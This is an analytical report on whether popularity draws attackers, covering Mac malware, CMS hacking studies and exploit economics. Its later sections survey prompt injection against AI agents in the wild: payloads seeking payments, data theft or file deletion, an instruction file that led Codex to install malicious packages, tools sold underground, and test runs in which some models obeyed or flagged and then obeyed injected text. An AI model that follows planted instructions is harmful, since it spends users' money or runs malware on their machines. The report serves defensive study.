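Several people have tried to identify when Macs' market share would be large enough to attract malware. Naraine saw a tipping point in 2008, Baumgartner saw the effect of a 5% share in 2011, and Greenberg arrived at 6.5% in 2012, after Flashback. SecurityWeek complained that antivirus companies had been wrongly predicting a wave of Mac malware since 2005, though it misreported O'Donnell's forecast of 16% as 5% to 10%. TUAW quoted a reader who pointed out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does eventually come. With a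 prediction every year, one was bound to come shortly before an outbreak.

O'Donnell at least published a number four years before Flashback, along with the assumptions behind it.

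## Statistical studies of popularity and attack

The Mac record covers one small platform with one large outbreak. To find out whether popularity itself attracts attackers, researchers need to compare many platforms of different sizes and count both the machines attackers hit and those they left alone. Websites suit this better than desktop computers. Millions of site owners use a *content management system* (CMS), software such as WordPress or Joomla that lets people publish pages without writing code, and visitors can often tell which system a site runs.

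### Hacked servers and a random sample

In *Identifying Risk Factors for Webserver Compromise*, Vasek and Moore used the case-control method from medicine. A medical researcher can compare people with lung cancer to people without it and check how many in each group smoked. Vasek and Moore compared hacked websites to ordinary ones and checked what software each group ran.

Vasek and Moore studied two sets of hacked sites. About 30,000 web domains had hosted phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another company to collect passwords, in the seven weeks to January 2013. About 11,000 others had suffered a search-redirection attack, in which criminals alter a site so that people who reach it by searching for a drug are sent to an unlicensed pharmacy. For comparison, Vasek and Moore drew 210,496 domains at random from the register of all .com addresses, rather than pairing each hacked site with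 a similar one that had not been hacked. *Tracking How Cybercriminals Compromise Websites to Sell Counterfeit Goods* (Wadleigh, 2015) describes how they identified the software. Many systems write their name, and sometimes their version, into a hidden tag on each page.

The results are odds ratios. Suppose the hacked group has 40 WordPress sites for every 20 with no CMS, and the random sample has 10 for every 50. The odds are 2 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so the ratio is 10. If attackers picked sites at random, the ratio would be about 1 however many sites ran WordPress. A ratio above 1 therefore means that WordPress sites are hacked more than in proportion to their numbers, whereas Pogue expected attacks on the Mac to be proportional to its share.

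Moore (2016), in *A scientific approach to fighting web-based cybercrime*, gave these odds ratios, all relative to sites with no CMS:

| System | Phishing | Search redirection |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress | 4.41 | 17.08 |
| Joomla | 7.05 | 23.82 |
| Zen Cart | 4.80 | 2.35 |
| Drupal | 0.78 | 6.56 |
| Blogger | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| TYPO3 | 0.14 | 4.20 |
| Homestead | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Wadleigh, who worked with Vasek and Moore on a later version of the study, reports their finding that the more popular a system was, the greater the risk to sites that used it. The table only loosely fits this finding. WordPress was the most popular system, but Joomla sites had odds 60% higher for phishing and 39% higher for search redirection. Zen Cart, which runs online shops, also had higher odds than WordPress for phishing. Blogger and Homestead, where a company runs the servers and customers can change little, had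 the lowest odds. Moore described the systems with low odds as both less popular and less customizable. Limited customization could reduce risk by preventing site owners from installing flawed add-ons, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of popularity.

The comparison with sites that have no CMS also exaggerates the effect of popularity. Many of those sites are simple pages with no login or database, so there is less to break into. For search redirection, the samples also differ in how active the sites are. The researchers found the hacked sites by searching for drugs, and a site has to be fairly active to appear in search results, whereas a random sample of .com addresses includes many that hardly anyone visits. If active sites are more likely to run WordPress, WordPress will look dangerous even if attackers don't care what software a site runs.

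A later test by Wadleigh suggests that the choice of comparison group matters a lot. In the summer of 2015 he searched for 25 luxury brands, looked for hacked results that redirected shoppers to counterfeit stores, and compared them with other results from the same searches. Sites built with a CMS had about 1.6 times the odds of being hacked, compared with 17 for WordPress and 24 for Joomla in the earlier study. The two tests differ in other ways, since the earlier one covered drugs rather than luxury goods and the 1.6 is for all systems together. Some of the unhacked results were also shops that criminals had built themselves. Still, the ratio of 17 probably reflects the choice of comparison group as much as attackers' preferences.

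The odds also don't show whether risk rises smoothly with popularity or jumps once a system reaches a certain size. They cover only seven systems, and two of the less popular ones have higher phishing odds than the market leader.

### Why up-to-date sites were hacked more

The study's most surprising result was that sites running outdated software were less likely to be hacked. This held for WordPress itself, where the newest versions had the most hacked sites relative to their numbers, and for many of its plugins (add-ons that provide features such as contact forms). Wadleigh could determine the version of 19 popular plugins. For 14 of them, the sites with the current version had been hacked more often. With the plugin Contact Form 7, 33.9% of the up-to-date sites in the sample were hacked ones, against 24.5% of the outdated sites. (These percentages are far above the real rate of hacking,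 because the researchers deliberately collected so many hacked sites.)

Wadleigh's explanation is that attackers write for the latest version because it has the most users, which is the market-share argument on a smaller scale. This would be better evidence for that argument than any comparison of Windows with the Mac, because successive versions of one program are much more alike than two operating systems.

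But a simpler explanation is that busy sites are both better maintained and more attractive to attackers, so sites with updated software would be hacked more often even if attackers ignored version numbers. Vasek and Moore's design doesn't rule this out. People update the sites they still use, and a criminal who wants visitors from search engines has little use for an abandoned one. Wharton Magazine's *Armed with Analytics to Fight Cyberrisk* describes an analysis in which a site's own popularity raised its risk, even among sites ranked in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

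Vasek (2014), in *Hacking is not random*, followed WordPress sites after they had been hacked. Owners later updated fewer than 5% of them, but attackers broke into those again only about half as often as the rest, so it would be wrong to conclude that updating is dangerous. Owners who updated may have been more careful in other ways, and updating may therefore explain only part of the difference. Since owners updated so few sites after an attack, later updates probably don't explain why hacked sites looked up to date.

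Wadleigh also counted how many of the 50 most popular plugins each WordPress site used. The odds of being hacked were 1.6 times as high for sites with two of them as for sites with none, and about twice as high for sites with ten or more. A site with more plugins has more places for a flaw, but it is also likely to be busier. The odds ratios for individual plugins vary too much for popularity to explain them. MM Forms Community, a plugin for building forms, had an odds ratio of 26, although the confidence interval runs from 5 to 634. TimThumb, an image tool that led to a wave of break-ins in 2011, had a ratio of 0.81.

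### Plugins with more users have more known flaws

WordPress plugins vary much more in popularity than content management systems do, from fewer than ten installations to well over 100,000. *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins* (Ruohonen, 2019) covers 1,657 plugins with at least one publicly known vulnerability, and 2,629 vulnerabilities in all. Ruohonen reasoned that few people would search an unpopular plugin for flaws, so popular plugins should have more known vulnerabilities.

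About a quarter of these plugins had more than one known vulnerability. Ruohonen estimated how the odds of having more than one changed with the number of installations, holding constant the plugin's reviews, how recently its developer had updated it, whether WordPress had withdrawn it, and whether its developer had written others. He also estimated how the number of vulnerabilities changed with installations. The ratios below come from his coefficients and compare each group with plugins that had fewer than 100 installations.

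| Installations | Coefficient (log odds) | Odds of several known flaws | Number of known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 999 | 0.644 | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 1.118 | 3.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 1.610 | 5.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 100,000 or more | 2.131 | 8.4 times | 2.3 times |

The odds appear to rise smoothly, multiplying by between 1.6 and 1.9 with each tenfold increase in installations from 100 to 100,000. The number of flaws rises faster in the last group, but that group has no upper limit and includes the largest plugins, so this is weak evidence of a jump.

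Popularity also leaves much of the difference between plugins unexplained. Given one plugin with several known flaws and one with a single known flaw, the number of installations correctly identifies which is which about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These figures count reported vulnerabilities, not attacks. A vulnerability enters a database because somebody looked for it, found it and reported it, often a researcher who wants the developer to fix it. An unpopular plugin with no known flaws may be well written, or nobody may have checked it. Ruohonen calculated that roughly 5% of the more than 55,000 available plugins had ever been vulnerable (his own count of plugins gives 3%), but he acknowledged that many had presumably never been audited. Age, which his model doesn't adjust for, could also produce part of the slope, since older plugins have had more time to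 gain users and to have their flaws found.

Attackers ignore most reported flaws. Studies of attacks on ordinary internet users have found that attackers exploit about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. So a plugin with five known flaws isn't necessarily attacked more than a plugin with one.

### An attacker who avoids work

Criminals leave 99.8% of the known flaws alone. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that this is because building a reliable exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) takes a lot of work, so mass attackers keep using the exploits they have until those stop paying.

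Let *N* be the number of machines that a criminal might attack, and *θ* the fraction with the flaw that the exploit uses. Owners gradually install patches, at a rate *λ*. After time *t*, the number still vulnerable is

*Nθe*^(−*λt*).

The paper cites evidence that patching 90% of vulnerable machines can take more than six months. If it takes exactly six months, *λ* is about 4.6 a year, and the number of vulnerable machines halves every 55 days. An exploit that could reach 400,000 machines on its first day can reach 40,000 after six months and 4,000 after a year.

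A second exploit costs *C* to build and adds a fraction Δ*θ* of machines that the old one can't reach. Let each vulnerable machine bring in *r* a year, and let *δ* be the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. Adding up the income from the extra machines as their owners patch them, the new exploit covers its cost only if

*rN*Δ*θ*/(*λ* + *δ*) > *C*.

We can solve this break-even threshold for the installed base, *N*. Suppose an exploit costs $50,000, reaches an extra 10% of machines, and earns $1 a year from each, with *δ* at 10%. To break even, *N* must be at least 2.35 million, or 1.2 million if owners patch half as quickly. Flashback fits this pattern, since Apple's slow patching left Macs vulnerable for several extra weeks.

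Allodi and colleagues derive three main predictions. Mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second would mostly reach machines they can already get into. They will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and they will be slow to adopt new exploits, with gaps of at least 100 to 400 days by the paper's estimate.

They tested this on attacks that Symantec's software had detected on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. The data contained 1,573 distinct attack signatures (patterns by which the software recognises an attack), although the paper's subtitle refers to two million. The regressions use about 2.3 million records, each giving a pair of successive attacks and the number of machines that received both.

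For every type of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of the pairs involved the same exploit. The prediction of one exploit per version was less accurate. It held for browser plugins, but for server software, attacks on a second flaw in the same version were about as common as attacks on a different version, and for Internet Explorer they were more common. The Internet Explorer result came from a single pair of flaws in version 7. Their exploits had nearly identical code, so the second took almost no effort to build. This explanation is convincing and fits the model, but Allodi and colleagues looked for it only after the data contradicted their prediction.

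The regression gives some support to the idea that attackers' costs matter. When the second exploit used a flaw that was easy to exploit, the pair of attacks hit about 37% fewer machines, after adjusting for the users' location and habits. The model predicts this, because an exploit that costs less to build needs fewer victims to recover that cost. Similarly, pairs in which the second flaw gave the attacker more control than the first hit about 19% fewer machines. With more than two million records, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, and these two variables, together with the severity of the second flaw and the delay between attacks, explain only 1.7% of the variation in how many machines each pair hit. Adding the users' characteristics raises this to 13%.

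Old exploits may also persist for other reasons. Allodi and colleagues suggest that few people may have the skill to write new ones, or that criminals may have trouble finding suppliers. They think the first explanation is hard to reconcile with the many competing sellers on underground markets. Some of the attacks may also have come from old worms that were still spreading. The records include the flaws used by two of these, Sasser and Conficker, and a worm can go on attacking machines for years after its author has lost interest, without anyone weighing the cost of a new exploit. Symantec's software was also better at recognising old attacks than ones it had never seen, which would make attackers look slower to adopt new exploits than they were.

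The study doesn't test the market-share claim directly, because Allodi and colleagues couldn't measure what each machine earned or the number of potential targets, *N*, which is central to the theory. The data support the idea that building an attack is a large cost that criminals try to avoid, but they provide little evidence about how many users it takes to justify that cost.

### Exploit prices on a Russian market

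We can learn more about the cost from what criminals charge each other. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian-language forum where sellers offered exploits for mass attacks. Getting in took about six months because the administrators checked that applicants were already active on related hacking forums. Allodi could then read the forum's advertisements and discussions from 2010 to 2017.

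Exploits cost between $150 and $8,000. Some sellers offered them separately, others built them into malware, and others rented out *exploit kits*, web servers that attack whoever visits them, for a week to a month at a time. Allodi then checked which exploits Symantec had detected in large numbers. Exploits were more likely to appear in real attacks if they drew more discussion on the forum, and less likely if they were expensive.

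The fixed-cost argument predicts this. At the wholesale prices Herley cites for hijacked machines, a buyer who paid $150 for an exploit would need 800 to 1,500 infections to recover the money. A buyer who paid $8,000 would need 44,000 to 80,000, more than many small operators could expect to reach. Rental lowers the number by spreading the cost of an exploit over several customers. But price may not explain all of the difference. A seller might charge more for an exploit because only a few buyers will get it, or because it suits attacks on chosen victims.

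The forum also offers some indirect evidence about popularity. The exploits Allodi recorded over seven years affected only seven programs from three software companies, so sellers clearly concentrated on a few products. But the data don't show how many similar products they passed over, or whether those had too few users to be worth attacking or were just harder to break into.

### WordPress's 90%

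Security companies publish much larger numbers about popular platforms. According to Sucuri's *Hacked Website Report 2018* (2019), WordPress accounted for 90% of the infected sites the company cleaned up in 2018. ITPro's *90% of hacked CMS sites in 2018 were powered by WordPress* (2019) compared this with WordPress's market share of roughly 60%. The comparison suggests that attackers hit WordPress far more than its market share would explain. The odds that a hacked site runs WordPress are 9 to 1, while the odds for any site with a CMS are 1.5 to 1, so a WordPress site would appear to have six times the risk of others.

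That would be right if Sucuri's customers were a fair sample of all websites. They are people who chose to hire Sucuri, and the company's own report warns that the figures mainly reflect who its clients are. The apparent risk depends entirely on how many of those clients use WordPress:

| Share of Sucuri's customers who use WordPress | Risk to a WordPress site, relative to others |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 times |
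| 75% | 3 times |
| 90% | the same |
| 95% | about half |

The 2017 figures give another reason for doubt. WordPress made up 83% of cleaned sites that year, which by the same arithmetic would put its risk at a little over three times that of other systems. The apparent risk then nearly doubled in 2018, although WordPress's market share hardly changed and Sucuri knew of no mass infection that would account for the rise. Joomla's share of cleaned sites fell from 13.1% to 4.3% over the same period, more probably because Sucuri's clientele changed than because Joomla sites became three times as safe.

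Sucuri also found that 36.7% of the hacked WordPress sites were running an outdated version, compared with 87.5% of the hacked Joomla sites. The WordPress figure resembles Vasek and Moore's result but can't support it without a count of unhacked sites. WordPress updated itself automatically and Joomla didn't, so a random WordPress site was more likely to be current than a random Joomla site.

### What it would take to find a threshold

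Vasek and Moore's comparison and Ruohonen's study both link popularity to security problems, and Allodi's two studies support the idea that fixed costs discourage attacks. None of the four studies was designed to find how large a platform must be before attacks begin, and a smooth slope like Ruohonen's doesn't prove that there is no such threshold.

Each product can have a sharp threshold even if the average over many products rises smoothly. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of plugin, which become worth attacking at 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million users, because some hold card numbers and others only change the colour of a menu. Attackers would go after a quarter of the plugins with 5,000 users, half of those with 50,000 and three quarters of those with 500,000. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that there was no threshold. Herley's density condition gives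 good reason to expect thresholds to differ between products.

A better study would follow individual products as they grow. WordPress plugins are suitable because there are tens of thousands of them and their approximate installation numbers are public. Researchers could set up decoy websites that appear to run plugins of every size and record each attempt to attack them. This would avoid relying on data from a security firm's customers and would include plugins that nobody attacks. When a new flaw was disclosed, researchers would record how many installations the plugin had and whether attackers tried to exploit the flaw within, say, 90 days. They would compare flaws of the same type and difficulty in plugins that gave attackers access to similar things. If attacks were rare below a certain size and common just above it, that size would be a threshold.

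Even then, the researchers would need to know what the attacks cost and earned to tell a break-even threshold from a switching threshold. One clue would be whether attackers abandoned smaller plugins whenever someone disclosed a flaw in a large one. If they did, they were choosing between targets, but if they attacked both, each attack only had to cover its own cost.

Vasek and Moore have made the data from their original study public on Harvard Dataverse, so anyone can look for a jump among content management systems. The sample is probably too small to show one at the low end of market share, where it would matter most. A system that ran one .com site in 10,000 would appear only about 21 times among the 210,496 domains, and a few sites that happened to be well or badly run could make it look safe or dangerous.

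## Prompt injection against agents observed in the wild

Researchers can look for attacks on agents much as they look for hacked websites, because many payloads sit on public web pages. But planting instructions for an AI system isn't necessarily a crime, and a count of payloads doesn't separate experiments and pranks from attempts to make money. Only some of those attempts will have caused losses, and the count doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether prompt injection has become an industry, with criminals repeatedly earning money from it and sharing or selling the tools, as they did with Mac password stealers after 2023.

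### Two searches of the web

For *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for common injection phrases. Each monthly snapshot of the archive holds two to three billion pages. Most pages that contain such phrases are articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had the Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

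Google found prompt injections written as pranks, by site owners trying to improve AI summaries of their pages, by businesses promoting themselves, and by people trying to drive AI visitors away. A small number aimed to steal data, and some aimed to delete the files on a user's computer. Nearly all were crude. Google thought most came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking, and saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

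The number of malicious payloads rose by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. At that pace it would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also didn't mention adjusting for the size of the snapshots. If one held 2.2 billion pages and the other 2.9 billion, the count would rise by 32% even if payloads were no more common than before.

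For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as real payloads, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 payloads through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. The table gives the payloads' aims. Some payloads had more than one.

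| Aim | Payloads | Share of all payloads | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Overriding the system's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
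| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but it isn't necessarily criminal. Site operators planted 78% of all the payloads themselves, and many apparently wanted to spoil their pages for companies that collect text for AI systems. The main use of prompt injection for gain was promotion, such as getting AI systems to recommend a product or write only good reviews. Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine were aimed at the AI system's own instructions and four at keys or other secrets. The researchers had no category for payments.

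Probably far fewer than 15,387 people are behind these payloads. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the payloads, and one template appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 sites. Its presence there could result from a default setting in one piece of software rather than separate decisions.

### Why the counts are too low

The counts are a lower bound because searching the archive for known phrases misses payloads in images, most payloads in other languages, and any that use new wording. The search also misses everything outside the archive, including email, private documents and pages behind a login, where agents often have the most authority. A site can also hide its payload from the archive by showing it only to AI agents.

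The payloads the searches missed are unlikely to resemble the ones they found. A prankster can copy a famous phrase, but a thief who wants to get past security filters has good reason to avoid it and can ask an agent for a payment without it. The true share of payloads that seek money is therefore probably higher than these scans suggest, though we can't tell from them how much higher.

Neither team measured how many times agents read a payload. The payloads Khodayari and colleagues found were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on those ranked between 100,000 and a million, so most agents may rarely come across one.

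### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the payloads worked. They picked 100 different payloads, each on a real page, and had 13 models summarise every page in four formats. They read all 5,200 responses to see whether the model had followed the payload or pointed it out.

| Models | Runs | Obeyed the payload | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
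| Five medium-sized models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Three large models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Two whose makers keep them private, including GPT-5.4 | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The models followed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The format of the page mattered as much as the model. Compliance averaged 3.9% when the researchers removed the page's code and left only the text, compared with 1.1% when they left the code in. For the small models, text-only compliance reached 8%. The code probably lowers compliance because it shows which text is hidden from human visitors, so a model can detect that something is odd. Long pages of code also caused many runs to fail, but excluding those runs raises the 1.1% only to about 1.4%. In six runs, a model flagged the injected instructions and followed them anyway.

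The 1.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often criminals would succeed. Most of the 100 payloads came from people with no reason to test them, while a thief could keep rewriting a payload until it worked. The models also had no tools and were only summarising. A model that produces nonsense on request might still refuse to make a payment, but an agent might also pay a fee that seems to be part of its task.

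### Pages that ask agents for money

Security companies, which look specifically for malicious pages, found more payloads that seek money. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, published *Fooling AI Agents*. The most common aim in its data was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI moderators (9.5%). Unauthorised payments made up 6.2%. Unit 42 didn't say how many pages these percentages are based on.

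The first serious case Unit 42 reported, from December 2025, was a scam page selling "military" glasses. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. The reviewer had no money or passwords of its own, but it was valuable to the scammer because its approval could help the page reach human buyers. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this trick working on an AI ad reviewer in real use.

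The report describes twelve other cases. In four of them, the attacker tries to make an agent make a payment: for a software subscription, a donation, a $45 pair of running shoes, and a $5,000 transfer to a PayPal account. The last may well be a joke, since few people would let an agent send $5,000 to a stranger without asking.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a more plausible scheme. A fake documentation page for a software library appeared high in search results. An agent that visited the page to solve a programming problem would read that it needed a $3 licence key, payable by card or in cryptocurrency. The wallet had received only larger payments, which Zscaler thought might come from earlier attacks, so there is no evidence that any agent paid the $3.

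One GitHub account, which held ten code projects, linked to this page and nine similar sites. Judging by the projects' names, the pretexts included restaurant bookings and visa applications. One of the ten sites is the running-shoe page from Unit 42's report, so adding the two companies' cases together would count the same operator twice.

Zscaler then built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models on the fake documentation page, using no real money. The agent paid when running on four of them, two Llama models and two Gemini models. That is 15% of the models tested, but it isn't an estimate of the share of agents in use that would pay, because some models have far more users than others and many agents have to ask before spending money.

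Zscaler found a second page, which imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and was designed to get AI systems to recommend it as the real site. Two of the 26 models accepted it in at least one test, but none did when they could compare it with the real site.

Forcepoint, another security company, reported ten payloads on live websites in April 2026. Their intended uses included fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a summary of the research, treats the templates shared by several of these sites as a sign of organised activity. That is weak evidence, because the scan by Khodayari and colleagues found heavy reuse of templates among payloads that were mostly pranks and protests.

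### Attacks on coding agents

A coding agent can usually run commands on its user's computer, so an attacker who takes control of it can install ordinary malware. Several of the most serious cases of 2026 involve coding agents or similar tools.

In February 2026 a security researcher found nine malicious add-ons from a single publisher on ClawdHub, a marketplace where agents can get new abilities. According to Levi's *clawhub supply chain attack*, they had about 6,880 downloads. On June 3 a worm called Miasma put 57 malicious packages on npm, a large public library of JavaScript code. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a parallel attack in which the worm went directly into software projects on GitHub to reach the coding agents that work on them.

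That month, researchers at the security company Tenet planted instructions in fake bug reports, and agents at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' harmless test program, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. A criminal could have run malware with the same permissions as the developers who used those agents. Because companies were using the agents for actual work, the experiment is better evidence of the danger than a laboratory test on summaries.

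On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a similar attempt by criminals. A customer's Downloads folder contained an instruction file, of a kind that coding agents read automatically, telling the agent to install a package already known to be malicious. According to Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026), the company's software stopped the agent before any code ran, and its researchers couldn't work out how the file had got there.

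In Forever Security's own tests, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. About half of the company's customers start coding agents in the Downloads folder, according to VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them look easy. But the difference between 90% and 1.6% makes sense, because coding agents are supposed to obey instruction files in the folder they work in, whereas a model summarising a web page has no reason to follow instructions on it. A payload's chance of success therefore depends heavily on where the agent reads it, and an average over all payloads is a poor guide to how often the dangerous ones succeed.

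A week later somebody put a tampered version of the Claude Code extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor. It stayed there for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The attack used conventional malware, not prompt injection, but it shows that attackers are interested in people who use agent products.

### Injection tools for sale

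The best evidence of a trade in prompt injection comes from Proofpoint, a security company that monitors closed criminal forums. Its *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers were advertising programs that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing payloads, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The research dates from July 2026. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) covered it that month, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered it in August, so both articles report the same findings.

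An advertisement doesn't prove that anyone bought the product or made money with it. Proofpoint called the methods experimental, hadn't seen criminals use the email version regularly or at scale, and doubted whether agents would read one of the PDF payloads as intended. The tools cost about as much as the Windows stealer RedLine and far less than Atomic on the Mac. They may be cheap because they are easy to make, or because buyers don't expect to earn much with them. Tools can also go on sale years before a trade becomes common, as the 2011 kit for building Mac Trojans did.

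Proofpoint suspects that most criminals haven't changed their methods because deceiving people is still profitable. This is the switching-threshold argument, with people in place of Windows and agents in place of the Mac. But it applies only if attackers have to choose between the two. The fake documentation page that Zscaler found sought the same payment from people as from agents, and a scammer who already sends fraudulent emails could add a payload for agents to each one at almost no cost. For scammers who can target both, the relevant threshold is break-even, as it was for Flashback.

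### No confirmed theft

| Finding | Stage | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Most payloads in the two scans | Experiment, prank or protest by a site owner | Models obeyed in 1.6% of test runs |
| Tenet's fake bug reports | Experiment | Agents at over 100 companies ran harmless code |
| Promotion of products and websites | Attempt to profit | Unknown |
| Unit 42's scam advertisement | Attempt to profit | No confirmed success |
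| The ten linked sites (Zscaler) | Attempt to profit | No payment traced to an agent |
| Malicious add-ons (Levi) | Probably an attempt to profit | About 6,880 downloads |
| File in a Downloads folder (Forever Security) | Probably an attempt to profit | Blocked before any code ran |
| Injection tools (Proofpoint) | Beginnings of a trade in tools | Advertised, but no known income |

There is plenty of evidence for experiments and pranks, and good evidence that some people are trying to profit. Criminals have also begun to offer each other tools, which a repeatable business would need. But none of the investigators who found payloads on websites traced any money from an agent to an attacker. The malicious add-ons and the Miasma worm are more likely to have done real damage, although a download doesn't prove that anything was stolen.

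A lack of confirmed losses is weaker evidence that no thefts are occurring than it would be for malware like Flashback, which left infected machines to count. An agent that pays a false $3 fee leaves only an entry on a card statement. The user may think the fee was real, and a bank that reverses the charge would probably record it as ordinary card fraud. Small thefts could therefore be happening unnoticed. Criminals are less likely to be stealing large sums this way from many people without any public case, because many security companies are looking for one.

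### Which agents the payloads are built for

If attackers follow market share, they should build payloads for the most widely used agents, but the published evidence barely tests this. Khodayari and colleagues found 19 payloads in data fields labelled for ChatGPT and 19 in fields labelled for OpenAI. Even if none are duplicates, they make up only a quarter of 1% of the total. Most of the labels the researchers list refer to AI systems in general. The team sorted the payloads by the kind of system their writers seemed to be targeting, mainly AI search engines and programs that collect web pages, but didn't publish a count of the product names within the payloads. Google and Unit 42 didn't publish one either.

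Attackers may write general payloads for web pages simply because they can't control which agents will visit, and addressing all agents takes no more work than addressing one. Experiments would have to show whether the same payload works on many products. If it does, the relevant installed base is all of those agents combined, and a rarely used agent gets no protection from its small market share.

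The operator of the ten linked sites selected agents by task. An agent looking for a software library or booking a restaurant is more likely to have a payment method than one summarising the news. Herley's model predicts this kind of selection, which an attacker can make without knowing which product is most popular.

The coding cases have more specific targets. The file in the Downloads folder was meant to make Codex in particular install the package, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*. The tampered extension belonged to Claude Code. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* gives GitHub Copilot as an example of an assistant that the payloads Forcepoint found could exploit, but this doesn't show that the attackers were targeting it.

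These are all well-known products, which fits the market-share claim, but investigators also tend to examine products with many users. Levi discovered the malicious add-ons while auditing what he calls the largest open marketplace of its kind. An equally bad campaign on a small marketplace might have gone unnoticed. Similar files also worked on Claude Code when Forever Security tried them, so an attacker who targets one product first may not be limited to it.

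A direct test would count how often payloads name or suit each agent product, including products that no payload mentions, and compare those counts with how many people use each product. Khodayari and colleagues have released the text of the payloads in their study, so anyone could start counting. Whoever does so would first have to separate the pranks from the attempts to profit, because a joke about ChatGPT reflects only how famous it is.

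## Surveys and usage data on agents and their authority

Comparing payloads with market share requires knowing how many people use each agent, but the most quoted numbers are for chatbots. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI announced at the same event that more than 35 million people a week used its agents, Codex and ChatGPT Work. Counting every ChatGPT user as an agent user would overestimate the number of targets by a factor of about 34.

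### Coding and office agents

Codex began as a coding agent in April 2025. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is a similar agent for office workers. OpenAI's counts of their users rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | under 1 million | Codex |
| Early June | over 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | over 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
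| Late August | about 20 million | unclear |
| Late September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The June figure comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), which put knowledge workers at about 20% of users, with developers still the largest group. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* describes how OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app in July and began reporting its users together with those of ChatGPT Work. So part of the later growth comes from counting a second product. OpenAI also reset everyone's usage limits when the count reached 8 million, which gave people a reason to try the agents that week, and a weekly count includes anyone who tried one once.

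The August figure has two versions. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) quotes the head of Codex as saying that Codex had passed 20 million weekly users. It also cites internal figures, obtained by CNBC, of about 20 million for all of OpenAI's coding and work agents. These are probably the same total, attributed to Codex in one case and to all the agents in the other.

Anthropic's agents are harder to count. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it deserves more trust than a social media post. The prospectus says that adoption of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, "outpaced" that of Claude Code, its coding agent, at the same stage, but this comparison doesn't give the number of users for either.

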